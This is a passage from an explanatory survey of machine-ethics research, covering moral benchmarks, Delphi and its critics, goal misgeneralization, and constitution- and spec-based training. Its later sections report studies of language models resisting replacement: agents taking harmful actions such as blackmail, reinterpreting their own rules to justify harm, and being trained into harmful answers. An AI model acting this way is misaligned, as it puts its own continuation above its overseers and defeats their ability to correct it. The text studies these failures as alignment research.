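Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, who added up harms, Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) rank norms in *MoralityGym* to decide which should prevail when two conflict. Their benchmark has 98 gridworlds modelled on the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to harm some people to save others from a runaway trolley. A simulated robot has to reach a goal, and can pull levers or push people on the way. It gains 100 points for reaching the goal, and loses 1 for each step and 100 if it comes to harm. Harm to others doesn't affect these points, so the benchmark measures it separately.

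In one scenario, the robot can do nothing and let five people die, pull a lever so that three others die instead, or push one person into the trolley's path to save the five. The designer ranks two norms: avoid harming someone personally, and minimise deaths. The higher norm gets a weight of 200 and the lower one a weight of 1, so that even a 1% improvement on the higher norm outweighs any change on the lower one. Applying Rosen and colleagues' formula to each choice gives these scores, where 1 is perfect:

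| Robot's choice | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks higher | Score if minimising deaths ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the person | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

A score can therefore be close to 1 even when more people die than necessary. If avoiding personal harm ranks above saving lives, letting two more people die lowers the score by only 0.002.

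Rosen and colleagues trained some agents on the task reward alone and others on the task reward minus a weighted moral cost. They also tried two algorithms that keep the moral cost under a limit, PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO). The agent with the weighted cost did best in all 14 combinations of scenario and ranking they report, scoring between 0.786 and 0.996. CPO beat a randomly moving agent in 12 combinations, but PPO-Lagrangian did so in only one.

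CPO and PPO-Lagrangian solve the same formal problem, so the difference between them must come from the algorithms or their settings. The weighted agent also benefited from what Rosen and colleagues call expert reward shaping, and it might have done worse with a less carefully chosen weight. The comparison therefore does not show that penalizing violations always works better than limiting them. The weighted agent's training penalties were based on the same ranked norms used to score it. Its result shows that an agent can learn a ranking its designers have already turned into numbers, but not that it would apply the ranking in an unfamiliar situation.

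In one scenario involving self-sacrifice, the random agent got a moral score of 0.955, while the agent trained only on the task got 0.192. The random agent presumably did well because it seldom managed to do anything that broke the highest norm. The moral score ignores whether the robot reached its goal, so designers have to look at the moral score and task success together.

### Playing an android

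Researchers can also put language models into a game without training them on moral rewards, to see how they already behave. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used six chapters of *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game whose android heroes must choose between obeying people, protecting them and protecting themselves. The researchers tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since overtaken by newer models. The models received screenshots and dialogue, kept a running memory of the story and chose the androids' actions. The researchers rated the options for harmlessness, obedience and self-preservation, and converted each model's choices into scores from 0 to 1.

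Harmlessness scores ranged from 0.371 for GPT-4o mini to 0.684 for GLM-4.5V. The two models differed most in a chapter where an android has to disobey a man to protect a child. GLM-4.5V protected the child every time, and GPT-4o mini did so in 9.7% of cases. Eleven of the twelve models scored below 0.5 on obedience, but a low score is not necessarily a fault when obeying means standing by while a child gets hurt.

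In another chapter, an android can get information that would help protect people, but only by shooting another android. Li and colleagues compared this chapter with a short written version of the same dilemma. Nine of the twelve models made significantly different choices in the two versions, though the threshold for significance was fairly lenient (p < 0.1). In the written version, GPT-4.1 mini always shot the android and o3 did so 87.3% of the time, but neither ever did in the game. Adding the game's images and dialogue to the written version reduced o3's rate to 17.5%.

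The comparison shows that designers can't safely predict what a model will do in a detailed situation from its answer to a summary. The changes don't prove that the models are inconsistent, because the game includes events that the short version leaves out, and a person might reasonably decide differently after seeing them. The ratings are also debatable, since a model that refuses to shoot loses points for harmlessness.

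### The coin at the end of the level

A system can also carry its skills into a new setting and use them for the wrong purpose. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, avoiding enemies and obstacles on the way. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging the obstacles as skilfully as before.

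In goal misgeneralization, unlike reward hacking, the reward is correct. Reaching the coin and running to the right earned the same points in training, and running to the right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization requires both training varied enough to teach robust skills and a proxy, meaning another goal that coincides with the intended one in training but not later. They think most real problems meet both conditions, although this doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the proxy.

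A decent score can hide the problem, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a normally trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent could have done better only because it was more skilled at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the agent's behaviour by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. But designers have to vary the right feature. Training the *CoinRun* agent on 100,000 different levels didn't help because the coin was at the right-hand end of every one.

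Tennant and colleagues hoped that explicit moral rewards would address goal misgeneralization, since people can inspect what the designers rewarded. But the CoinRun agent's reward for the coin was also explicit, and their utilitarian model made much the same mistake as that agent. Cooperating maximised the total payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, and the model kept cooperating when it no longer did. Adding some games like Defective Coordination to its training might fix this, though teaching a norm may require far more varied training than teaching an agent to pursue a coin.

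Designers can only vary the proxies they think of. Suppose they train a care robot to respect refusals in a simulated ward where every patient refuses by saying "no". The robot might learn only to stop when it hears that word, and its record in the simulator would be as perfect as that of a robot that had learned the intended norm. To tell the two apart, the designers would need to include a patient who refuses by turning her head away. Without that test, the robot could later use the patience and good timing it had learned to keep pressing a real patient who refuses this way, which could easily do her more harm than a robot that broke down.

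## Training models to judge acts described in words

The weak point of the artificial conscience in the text adventures was the language model that judged acts. Other researchers have tried to build better models for this task by fine-tuning language models on large collections of human moral judgments. Unlike GenEth or the kidney program, these models take ordinary sentences as input.

### Learning from verdicts

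Training starts with pairs, each made up of a described situation and somebody's judgement of it. One pair might join "I used the food with permission" to the label "good". The model gives each possible label a probability, and training adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(label | situation)

where the sum runs over all the pairs. If the model gave a probability of 0.9 to the label a person chose, that pair adds about 0.11 to the loss. If it gave only 0.1, the pair adds 2.30.

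If ten people judge the same situation and seven call it wrong, the model's loss is lowest when it gives "wrong" a probability of 0.7. A well-trained model therefore reproduces the split in their judgments. But if a program prints only the most likely label, its user sees "it's wrong" and doesn't learn that three of the ten people disagreed.

ETHICS, a dataset that Dan Hendrycks and others published in 2021, was an early collection of this kind. It has five parts, on justice, duties, virtues, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. The commonsense part contains one- or two-sentence descriptions written by crowdworkers and longer ones from Reddit. ETHICS deliberately leaves out cases that divide people, such as mercy killing and capital punishment. A perfect score would therefore show that a model recognises wrongs that almost everyone recognises, but not how it handles hard cases.

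ETHICS later supplied some of the training data for Delphi, the Allen Institute program whose odd verdicts on mashed potatoes and genocide amused and alarmed its users. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, describe how they built Delphi's "moral textbook", the Commonsense Norm Bank, from existing datasets:

| Source | What people judged | Examples |
|---|---|---|
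| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb for everyday situations, taken from Reddit, an advice column and short stories | about 1,450,000 |
| Moral Stories | Moral and immoral ways of reaching a goal in a short story | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Possibly offensive online posts | 28,000 |
| ETHICS | Short, clear everyday cases | 21,000 |

People made fewer separate judgements than the 1.7 million the project's researchers often cite. Social Chemistry contains 292,000 rules of thumb, so each supplied about five examples. The researchers turned statements into questions, varied the grammar, added context and reversed rules. For example, they reversed the rule that it is kind to protect people's feelings to produce the statement that it is rude to do so, with the answer "no, it is kind". Crowdworkers made the original judgements, and most of those whose backgrounds are known were educated,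 white and American.

The researchers built Delphi from a version of Google's language model T5-11B that had extra training on commonsense questions. They chose this version because moral judgement often depends on facts about the world. For example, judging whether to let a child touch a socket with a coin requires knowing about electricity. They then fine-tuned the model on the Norm Bank for about three days. Given a situation, Delphi outputs a class (good, bad or up to the individual) and a short phrase such as "it's rude".

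### What Delphi's accuracy shows

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, report that their model, Delphi, was 92.8% accurate on examples held out of training. Three crowdworkers judged whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible, and the majority decided. Plausibility is an easier standard to meet than being the best answer. GPT-3 scored 60.2% on the same test, GPT-3.5 79.4% and GPT-4 79.5%.

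Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models need explicit moral teaching, but their comparison of Delphi with other models is uneven. Delphi had trained on over a million examples from the same sources and in the same format as the test questions, while the other models were given no examples in their prompts. When the researchers added examples to GPT-3's prompt, its accuracy rose to 82.8%. Many of its earlier errors probably occurred because the prompt hadn't shown what kind of answer they wanted.

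Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy after training on 0.1% of the data, or roughly 1,400 examples. The rest of the Norm Bank added about six percentage points. The language model apparently already contained most of what Delphi needed to predict these judgements.

In a better test of Delphi, the researchers wrote 259 situations to see whether its verdicts responded to context. Delphi called killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong, which a program that reacted only to the word "killing" couldn't have done. When added context changed people's judgement, Delphi's always moved in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases it also moved by the same amount.

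### Small changes of wording

Delphi's judgements still changed with wording in ways that are hard to defend. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that it called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Jiang's team admitted Delphi had trouble judging unlawful acts, such as running a red light in a hurry.

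Users picked these examples because they were striking, so they don't show how often Delphi failed. To measure bias more systematically, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, or about 105. The error rate was 6.07% for groups defined by wealth or class and zero for those defined by gender or sexual orientation.

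When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the error rate fell to 0.2%. They suggest that Delphi had picked up people's aspirations as well as their prejudices. Another explanation is that some of the original "errors" were defensible answers to a factual question. People in North Korea do lack rights in practice, and it is unclear whether the statement is about law, practice or morality. But Delphi rejected some rights for homeless people even with "should", which is much harder to excuse.

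Jiang and colleagues tried two ways to fix Delphi's errors. For Delphi+, they had crowdworkers correct Delphi's answers to 78,131 questions from the public, many of them about race, gender and other identities. Training on the corrections lowered the error rates on the rights test to 0.7% and 0.1%.

Their other repair is a hybrid system that combines Delphi with written rules. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", it produces paraphrases and also splits the sentence into "shooting a bear" and "save your child". Delphi labels each piece, and rules based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's moral principles, such as not killing, add their own labels. The program then searches for a set that keeps as many labels as possible with as few contradictions as possible, counting Delphi's label for the whole sentence three times as much as a rule's. The majority in that set decides the verdict. The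 hybrid did 3.7% better than Delphi on a set of difficult, morally charged questions from users and 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank.

Unlike Delphi alone, the hybrid also lets people see which labels led to a verdict. But its designers had to choose the rules and weights. They had claimed that learning from examples left less to their own moral views, and the hybrid gives up some of that advantage.

### From what people think to what is right

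Better accuracy wouldn't satisfy Delphi's best-known critics. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, call such systems unsafe at any accuracy. They had published an earlier version of their criticism, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a month after Delphi appeared. Their central argument goes roughly like this:

1. Delphi's training data record what certain people thought at a certain time.
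2. At best, then, Delphi can predict what those people would think about a new case.
3. But "it's wrong" is a claim about how people ought to act.
4. To get from the prediction to this claim, someone has to assume that the common view is correct.
5. Sometimes the common view is badly wrong. In parts of Europe, for example, most people hold prejudices against Roma.

Talat and colleagues compare this with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight that someone could check. They think it is a category error to treat morality like the weight of an ox.

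Their argument would hold without this claim about morality. Even if there are moral facts, averaging can't remove a prejudice that most people share, which was also the problem with letting voters decide what driverless cars should do.

Talat and colleagues also think that moral views improve through argument, as they did over slavery, and that nobody can argue with Delphi. The crowdworkers whose judgements it recombines don't know what it will output and can't withdraw anything. Talat and colleagues call the result "populism without democracy". They add that much of the Norm Bank isn't about morality. For example, drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is unwise rather than unethical, but Delphi's answer is "it's bad".

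Jiang and colleagues reply that they meant only to describe moral common sense. In the 2021 preprint they say that conclusions about how people should act would need further arguments, which they don't offer. In the journal article they say that they don't necessarily endorse the judgements in the Norm Bank and that Delphi isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions. They accept that crowds can be prejudiced, and base their remedy on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls first proposed finding patterns in many people's judgements, and later argued that principles of justice should correct those patterns. The hybrid system is a first attempt to make such corrections.

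They also respond to the objection that moral disagreement makes the whole project futile, for which they cite Talat and colleagues. They say research in law, anthropology and psychology has found important similarities between the moral systems of different societies.

That last reply doesn't address the central argument, because even a model trained on judgments shared by every society would still be describing what people think. The claim that Delphi only describes people's views is stronger, but Delphi's output doesn't fit it. A descriptive program would answer "about 70% of American crowdworkers would call this wrong". Such a program would be easy to build, since the model already calculates probabilities, and it would remove much of the objection to Delphi as a source of information.

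Describing Delphi's output as a prediction of crowdworkers' judgments wouldn't remove the objection to using it in other systems. Researchers have used Delphi to steer agents away from harmful actions in text games. When such a prediction decides what an agent may do, it works as a norm, and somebody has to defend using it. That most people would call an action harmful is probably a good enough reason to block it in a game, but it would be a poor reason for refusing to help a Roma family find a flat.

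### Whether a benchmark can measure ethics

Talat and colleagues object to what Delphi does with moral judgements. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue against scoring such judgements, on the grounds that no benchmark (a dataset together with a metric for comparing systems) can measure how ethical a system is.

LaCroix and Luccioni object, in part, to the common practice of using moral dilemmas as test questions. Philosophers wrote the trolley cases to explore why it might be acceptable to divert a trolley onto one person but not to push someone in front of it. The cases have no agreed answers, so researchers who use them this way misunderstand their purpose. LaCroix and Luccioni also think that researchers who build such tests assume, usually without noticing, that ethics is objective. They recommend talking about values instead of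 ethics, because this makes people ask whose values a system has.

The difficulty is clearest in choosing an answer key. If there are no objective moral facts, a key can only record somebody's values. A correct key could exist if there are such facts, but people who disagree about morality would also disagree about which key was correct. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that even if they were wrong about the nature of ethics, benchmarking would fail because of the situations systems encounter in the real world. More capable systems also have many more ways to fail.

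This is convincing as an argument against a single score for being ethical. It doesn't make moral benchmarks useless, because they can support more modest claims:

- **Agreement with a named group.** Delphi's 92.8% is evidence that its answers to short everyday questions would seem plausible to similar American crowdworkers.
- **Compliance with a stated rule.** A hospital can test whether a model follows its policy on patients who refuse treatment, whatever philosophers think of the policy.
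- **Consistency.** A model that accepts an act in one wording and condemns it in another has gone wrong somewhere, and nobody needs to know the right verdict to see it. Someone does have to judge that the difference in wording is morally irrelevant, but people can often agree on that.
- **Serious failure.** If a model approves of genocide because it creates jobs, it fails by any moral standard worth considering.

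Evidence of failure is therefore stronger than evidence of success. One terrible answer can show that a model is unfit to give moral advice, but a model that has given a thousand good answers may still fail on a different kind of question. LaCroix and Luccioni could probably accept all four claims, but they rule out adding such results together to claim that one model is more ethical than another.

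### The right verdict for an irrelevant reason

A benchmark of verdicts can also give full marks to a model that has learned the wrong thing. Suppose one model condemns giving a patient medicine against her will, while another simply reacts to the word "secretly". This invented example shows what each would answer:

| Described act | Model that tracks the refusal | Model that reacts to "secretly" |
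|---|---|---|
| Secretly stirring a pill into the jam of a patient who has refused it | Wrong | Wrong |
| Stirring a pill into the jam of a patient who asked for it that way | Fine | Fine |
| Stirring a pill into the jam of a patient who has refused it, while she isn't looking | Wrong | Fine |
| Secretly planning a birthday party for a patient | Fine | Wrong |

If the benchmark contained only the top two rows, both models would score 100%. Real data could easily have the same gap, because people who describe a deception tend to use words like "secretly". To reveal the difference between the models, testers have to vary the wording and the morally relevant facts independently.

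Asking the model to explain its verdict would be a weaker test. Its explanation might be that the patient had refused, because people usually give that reason for such a verdict, even if the word "secretly" had caused the model's verdict.

Testers have the same problem as the designers of the coin game, who could only vary the features they thought of. Paraphrasing helps because nobody has to suspect a particular word beforehand. A program can rewrite every case in ten ways, and a person can investigate if the verdict changes in any of them. But this method won't reveal a cue that survives all ten rewordings.

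### Scoring the reasoning

Researchers have begun to score the reasoning behind a model's verdicts, because the verdicts alone reveal so little. Aaron Snoswell, Daniel Kilov and Seth Lazar (2026) reviewed how researchers evaluate the moral competence of language models. They found that some researchers assess the justifications models give, but usually through surface checks, such as consistency, or subjective ratings. These researchers don't test whether the reasoning supports the decision. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar want researchers to divide moral reasoning into steps and judge performance by expert standards.

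*MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, scores a model's reasoning about each scenario against a rubric, a list of criteria specific to that scenario. For the pill in the jam, a model might earn credit for noting the refusal, considering what would happen if the patient missed the dose, and looking for an honest alternative.

*Position*, an August 2026 paper by Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, points out several weaknesses in this method. A model may earn credit for listing considerations that have no effect on its conclusion, or lose credit for taking something into account without spelling it out. The rubrics also mix criteria drawn from moral theories with criteria about outcomes, which makes it hard to tell whether a model misunderstood a norm or misapplied it.

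*MoReBench* corrects its scores for length so that models can't score higher just by writing more, but this correction can favor short answers that leave out relevant points. Suppose one answer meets eight criteria in 800 words and another meets six in 300. On a simple count per hundred words, the shorter answer scores twice as high, though it misses two criteria and may show less of the model's reasoning. Kierans and colleagues warn that less transparent models can score higher for this reason.

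### Values and norms

Kierans and colleagues think most moral benchmarks measure only half of what matters. They distinguish between the values a model's answers reflect and its ability to apply norms to cases, and define a task for each:

- **The moral value problem.** Given a question q and a population π, predict P(j | q, π), the share of the population that would give each judgement j.
- **The moral norm problem.** Given a question q and a moral theory T, produce a judgement j and a justification r that correctly derives j from the principles of T and the relevant features of the case.

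A model can do well at either task and badly at the other. It might accurately predict that 70% of Americans would condemn hiding the pill but fail to identify which principle forbids it. Another model might correctly apply a rule about consent and reach a verdict that most people reject.

Delphi was built for the value problem. Its makers also fine-tuned it on 100 examples from each part of ETHICS, including the parts based on particular moral theories, and it did better than comparable models. This shows that it could learn to predict a theory's verdicts, but not that it could derive them from the theory, because it gave no justification that anyone could check.

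Researchers often measure values and then draw conclusions about norms. Many use questionnaires based on Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people care about, such as harm and fairness. But a utilitarian and a follower of Kant may care equally about harm and still disagree about whether to hurt one person to save five. Kierans and colleagues report a study in which models gave consistent answers within each of two such questionnaires, but endorsed abstract values that conflicted with their judgements of concrete cases. None of the nine benchmarks that Kierans and colleagues compare, including ETHICS and MoReBench, has everything they think a test of norms needs.

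They propose that experts in several ethical traditions build shared datasets of principles and their correct applications. This would partly answer LaCroix and Luccioni, since testing whether a conclusion follows from a theory doesn't assume that the theory is true. But experts also disagree about what follows from a theory. Hooker and Kim's ambulance driver passed or failed their test depending on how he described his plan. A hospital's consent policy might be a better starting point than Kant's ethics, because the hospital keeps records of how staff have applied it and someone has the authority to settle disputes.

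Lazar and others have tried a different test, which covers noticing what matters in a situation as well as reasoning about it. *NORA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) requires a competent system to notice the relevant features of a scene, reason sensibly about them and reach a reasonable conclusion. It shows models short first-person videos of everyday moments and asks what to do next. People annotated 190 of the clips and language models annotated another 1,230. Each annotation links visible facts to reasons, and reasons to actions. In a clip of someone mowing a lawn, for instance, a person standing nearby might be a reason to stop the mower.

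The score combines three parts, each between 0 and 1:

R = (Q_A × Q_F × Q_S)^(1/3)

Q_A measures whether the model found reasonable actions, Q_F whether it found the relevant facts, and Q_S whether it connected each action to the right facts and reasons. Because the parts are multiplied together, a model with no support for its actions scores zero.

The researchers tested the score by deliberately worsening correct answers. When they kept the right actions and facts but substituted wrong reasons, the overall score fell only to 0.830. With generic reasons, it was 0.804, even though Q_S was only 0.524. A model could therefore give poor reasons every time and still get a fairly high overall score, so anyone using the benchmark to detect right answers given for wrong reasons should check Q_S separately.

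Li, Ma and colleagues tested 12 models that can process video. The models often suggested plausible actions and noticed relevant facts, but had trouble finding the full range of reasonable actions and connecting them to the right reasons. Models supported their chosen action better when told to list facts, reasons and actions explicitly. The models only answered questions about what to do, and a model that acts may behave differently.

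To check the annotations, two people independently annotated 20 of the clips. Their agreement was 0.91 for reasons but only 0.61 for the best action. The sample is small, but if the pattern holds, researchers may be able to grade a model's reasons more reliably than its verdicts, although most moral benchmarks are based on the opposite assumption.

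## Training language models on written principles and their reasons

Delphi's makers used hundreds of thousands of human judgements to teach a model what people consider wrong. A developer can instead state the norms in ordinary sentences, in a document called a constitution or a model spec, and have a language model apply them. The document sets out how a model should behave and sometimes why.

### Constitutional AI

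The AI company Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started from a model that they had trained only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. Their method has two phases, the first consisting of steps 1 to 4:

1. The researchers give the model a request meant to draw out a harmful answer, such as how to hack into a neighbour's wifi. The model suggests an app.
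2. They ask the model to criticise its answer using a written principle, for instance by identifying anything harmful, unethical or illegal in it. The model replies that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy.
3. They ask it to rewrite the answer to remove the fault. They can repeat the second and third steps, drawing a principle at random each time.
4. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the final answers.
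5. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a language model chooses the one that better fits a principle.
6. The researchers combine these choices with human judgements of helpfulness and train a preference model, which gives any answer a score.
7. They train the fine-tuned model further by reinforcement learning, with the score as its reward.

The constitution's principles affect the finished model only through the revisions and comparisons that another model made using them. The finished model doesn't consult the constitution when it answers.

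Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for harm. The new models also explained their refusals, while the older ones tended to evade the question. But the comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while those who labelled the earlier training data had rewarded evasion.

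Bai and colleagues used only about ten principles, which anyone can read. Training on human feedback usually takes tens of thousands of labels, and nobody can summarise their combined effect. But a short principle leaves much unspecified. The Andersons' ethicists had to say how much harm each action involved, whereas here what counts as harmful depends on whatever the model learned in earlier training.

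### Rules and judgement in current documents

The documents developers now use are much longer than ten sentences, and they differ in how much they leave to the model's judgment. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instructs models to follow a "chain of command". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every instruction has a level of authority, which depends partly on whether it comes from OpenAI, a developer who builds on the model, or a user. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority.

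Developers and users can't override hard rules, such as refusing to help someone make a bomb. Defaults apply until someone asks for something else. A model normally shouldn't insult a user, but it may if she asks it to roast her. The document also includes short examples of good and bad answers. If a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one without asking her to justify the business.

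OpenAI doesn't want its models to try to benefit humanity on their own initiative. If the models used OpenAI's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, the company would be making moral judgments for everyone who uses them.

Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of separate principles, but the company now thinks that models need to understand why it wants them to behave in certain ways. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules". Anthropic hopes that its model, Claude, will understand the relevant considerations well enough to work out any rules the company might have written, and to act well where those rules would fail.

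Suppose a company builds a medicine reminder on a language model, and a user says she is skipping tonight's dose and doesn't want to discuss it. A model trained mainly on rules would look for an instruction about refusals and check that nothing with more authority overrides it. A model trained mainly to use judgement would consider how dangerous missing the dose would be and whether she seemed confused. The company could predict and test the first model's behaviour more easily, but the second might do better with a patient nobody had foreseen. Dancy hoped for roughly this from machines that don't rely on principles.

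The contrast is a matter of degree. Anthropic keeps some firm rules, partly because they make behaviour more predictable. OpenAI expects that as systems become more autonomous, trust in them will also depend on skills that rules can't fully capture, such as reasoning well about human values in context.

### Reading about the rules first

Developers have mostly relied on argument to choose between rules and judgement. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to compare documents by experiment on fairly small models. It tries to solve a version of the problem in the coin game, because a set of example conversations also fits more than one lesson.

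Their solution was to teach the model beforehand what the examples are supposed to show. The training has two stages:

- **Midtraining.** After a model has learned from a huge amount of ordinary text, it trains on machine-written documents that discuss its spec, including the reasons behind it.
- **Alignment fine-tuning.** The model then trains on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the spec requires.

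In their first test, Li and colleagues wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec attributed these to a preference for affordable things and the other to a preference for American things. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

The copies learned different values from the same conversations. The first came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations generalised less well, so the fine-tuning also contributed.

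Fine-tuning on preferences without explanatory documents can have stranger results. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two versions of a Qwen model, one trained to favour coastal teams and the other southern teams. Both versions occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, when the original model almost always gave 9, and they didn't show the expected split into liberal and conservative views. The models and preferences differ from those in the cheese experiment, so the comparison isn't properly controlled, but it suggests that designers can't rely on a model to infer the value behind a list of preferences.

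### Results in the office scenarios

Li and colleagues then used the method on a more serious problem. They tested models in simulated office scenarios where an e-mail agent discovers that it may be replaced and can do something harmful to prevent this. Each fine-tuning conversation had only one exchange and used no tools.

They compared their method with a baseline taken from deliberative alignment, which trains a model on reasoning about its spec as well as on the answers. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions.

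| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 68% | 54% |
| Deliberative-alignment baseline | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither midtraining nor fine-tuning alone came close to these results. The baseline reproduces only the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, so the table doesn't show how the complete method would have performed.

The spec was also well suited to the test. It discussed how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model should distrust the thought that its ends justify its means. It drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The model had read at length about the temptation in the test scenarios, although the scenarios took a new form.

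A more general constitution may not help as much. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with rules about honesty and avoiding harm. In similar office scenarios, two of the trained models took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original, and the third did so about as often. They used a different model and a longer training process, so the constitution's content may not explain the difference. Still, a rule against harm may not cover every temptation that the constitution leaves out.

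How much midtraining helps also depends on how much fine-tuning follows. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens (words or parts of words) and varied the number of fine-tuning conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With midtraining, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer conversations for a comparable result. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer when the conversations had no written reasoning, and 10 times fewer when they did.

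But when Qwen3-32B was trained on the most conversations with reasoning, fine-tuning alone did about as well as midtraining plus fine-tuning, and both methods brought harmful actions close to zero. Li and colleagues acknowledge that midtraining might add little to heavy training on reasoning. The scenarios may also have been too easy to show a remaining difference. These results come from only one training run at each size.

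Midtraining could still help developers who want to avoid training a model's reasoning directly. People who monitor a model want its written reasoning to show what it is about to do, and training that reasoning to look good could make it less informative. On both Qwen models, midtraining followed by fine-tuning on answers alone beat fine-tuning on answers with reasoning.

### Reasons or more rules

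Anyone writing a constitution has to decide whether to devote more of it to reasons or to detailed rules. Li and colleagues compared these options using three specs that shared five core rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules. The second and third specs were equally long, and the amount of training data was the same for all three.

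Both additions reduced harmful actions in the office scenarios. They also reduced what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. For example, a model with a rule about protecting its company might conclude that the rule requires it to blackmail the manager who wants to replace it.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
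|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Reasons did better than subrules on both models, though the evidence comes mainly from Qwen2.5-32B because Qwen3-32B had so little misuse to begin with. A plausible explanation is that a reason helps a model work out what a rule covers. For example, if a robot has learned that the rule on refusals protects a patient's right to decide, it has grounds to treat a turned head as a refusal, even without a subrule about that gesture.

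Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* also reported a benefit from explanations, but Khursheed and colleagues found almost none. They wrote three constitutions with the same five rules, including one about cheese and one about favouring America. The first gave no reasons, the second justified the rules by the fact that the constitution assigned them, and the third based every rule except the one about America on American interests. The resulting models scored about the same on tests of honesty, misalignment and capability.

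Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems, which broke the rule against helping with serious harm. Training on a constitution slowed the models' shift towards harmful answers but didn't stop it. After 60 steps, these models gave harmful answers to 60% of the disguised requests, against 82% for gpt-oss-20b without constitutional training. After 120 steps, there was little difference.

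In 92% of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models first reasoned that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The model without constitutional training did this in 34% of its harmful answers. This reasoning looks very much like policy misuse, and the constitution with reasons didn't make it less common.

The two results don't flatly contradict each other. Li and colleagues didn't reward their models for breaking the rules, and they wrote substantial explanations meant to make each rule follow naturally. Khursheed and colleagues' third constitution says that the model should avoid serious harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That reason gives a model little help in deciding whether a shiv counts as serious harm. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model on each constitution, which makes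 small differences hard to detect. Some evidence suggests that good explanations help, but it is too early to say that reasons generally work better than rules.

### How easily later training undoes the effect

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a larger version of the cheese experiment. Their models chose which of five fictional ships to send on a trading run. Some models first read documents about dispatchers who followed a charter with seven clauses, and others read about dispatchers who maximised profit. All of them then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

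The cheese result replicated on GLM-4.5-Air, which is more than ten times the size of the model Li and colleagues had used. When the motives conflicted, the version trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the version trained on text about profit chose the more profitable option 92% of the time.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured the opposite motive. After this change, the first model followed the charter 13% of the time, and the second chose profit 46% of the time. Yet the first model could still recite the charter and said it preferred following rules to making a profit, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change in its behaviour.

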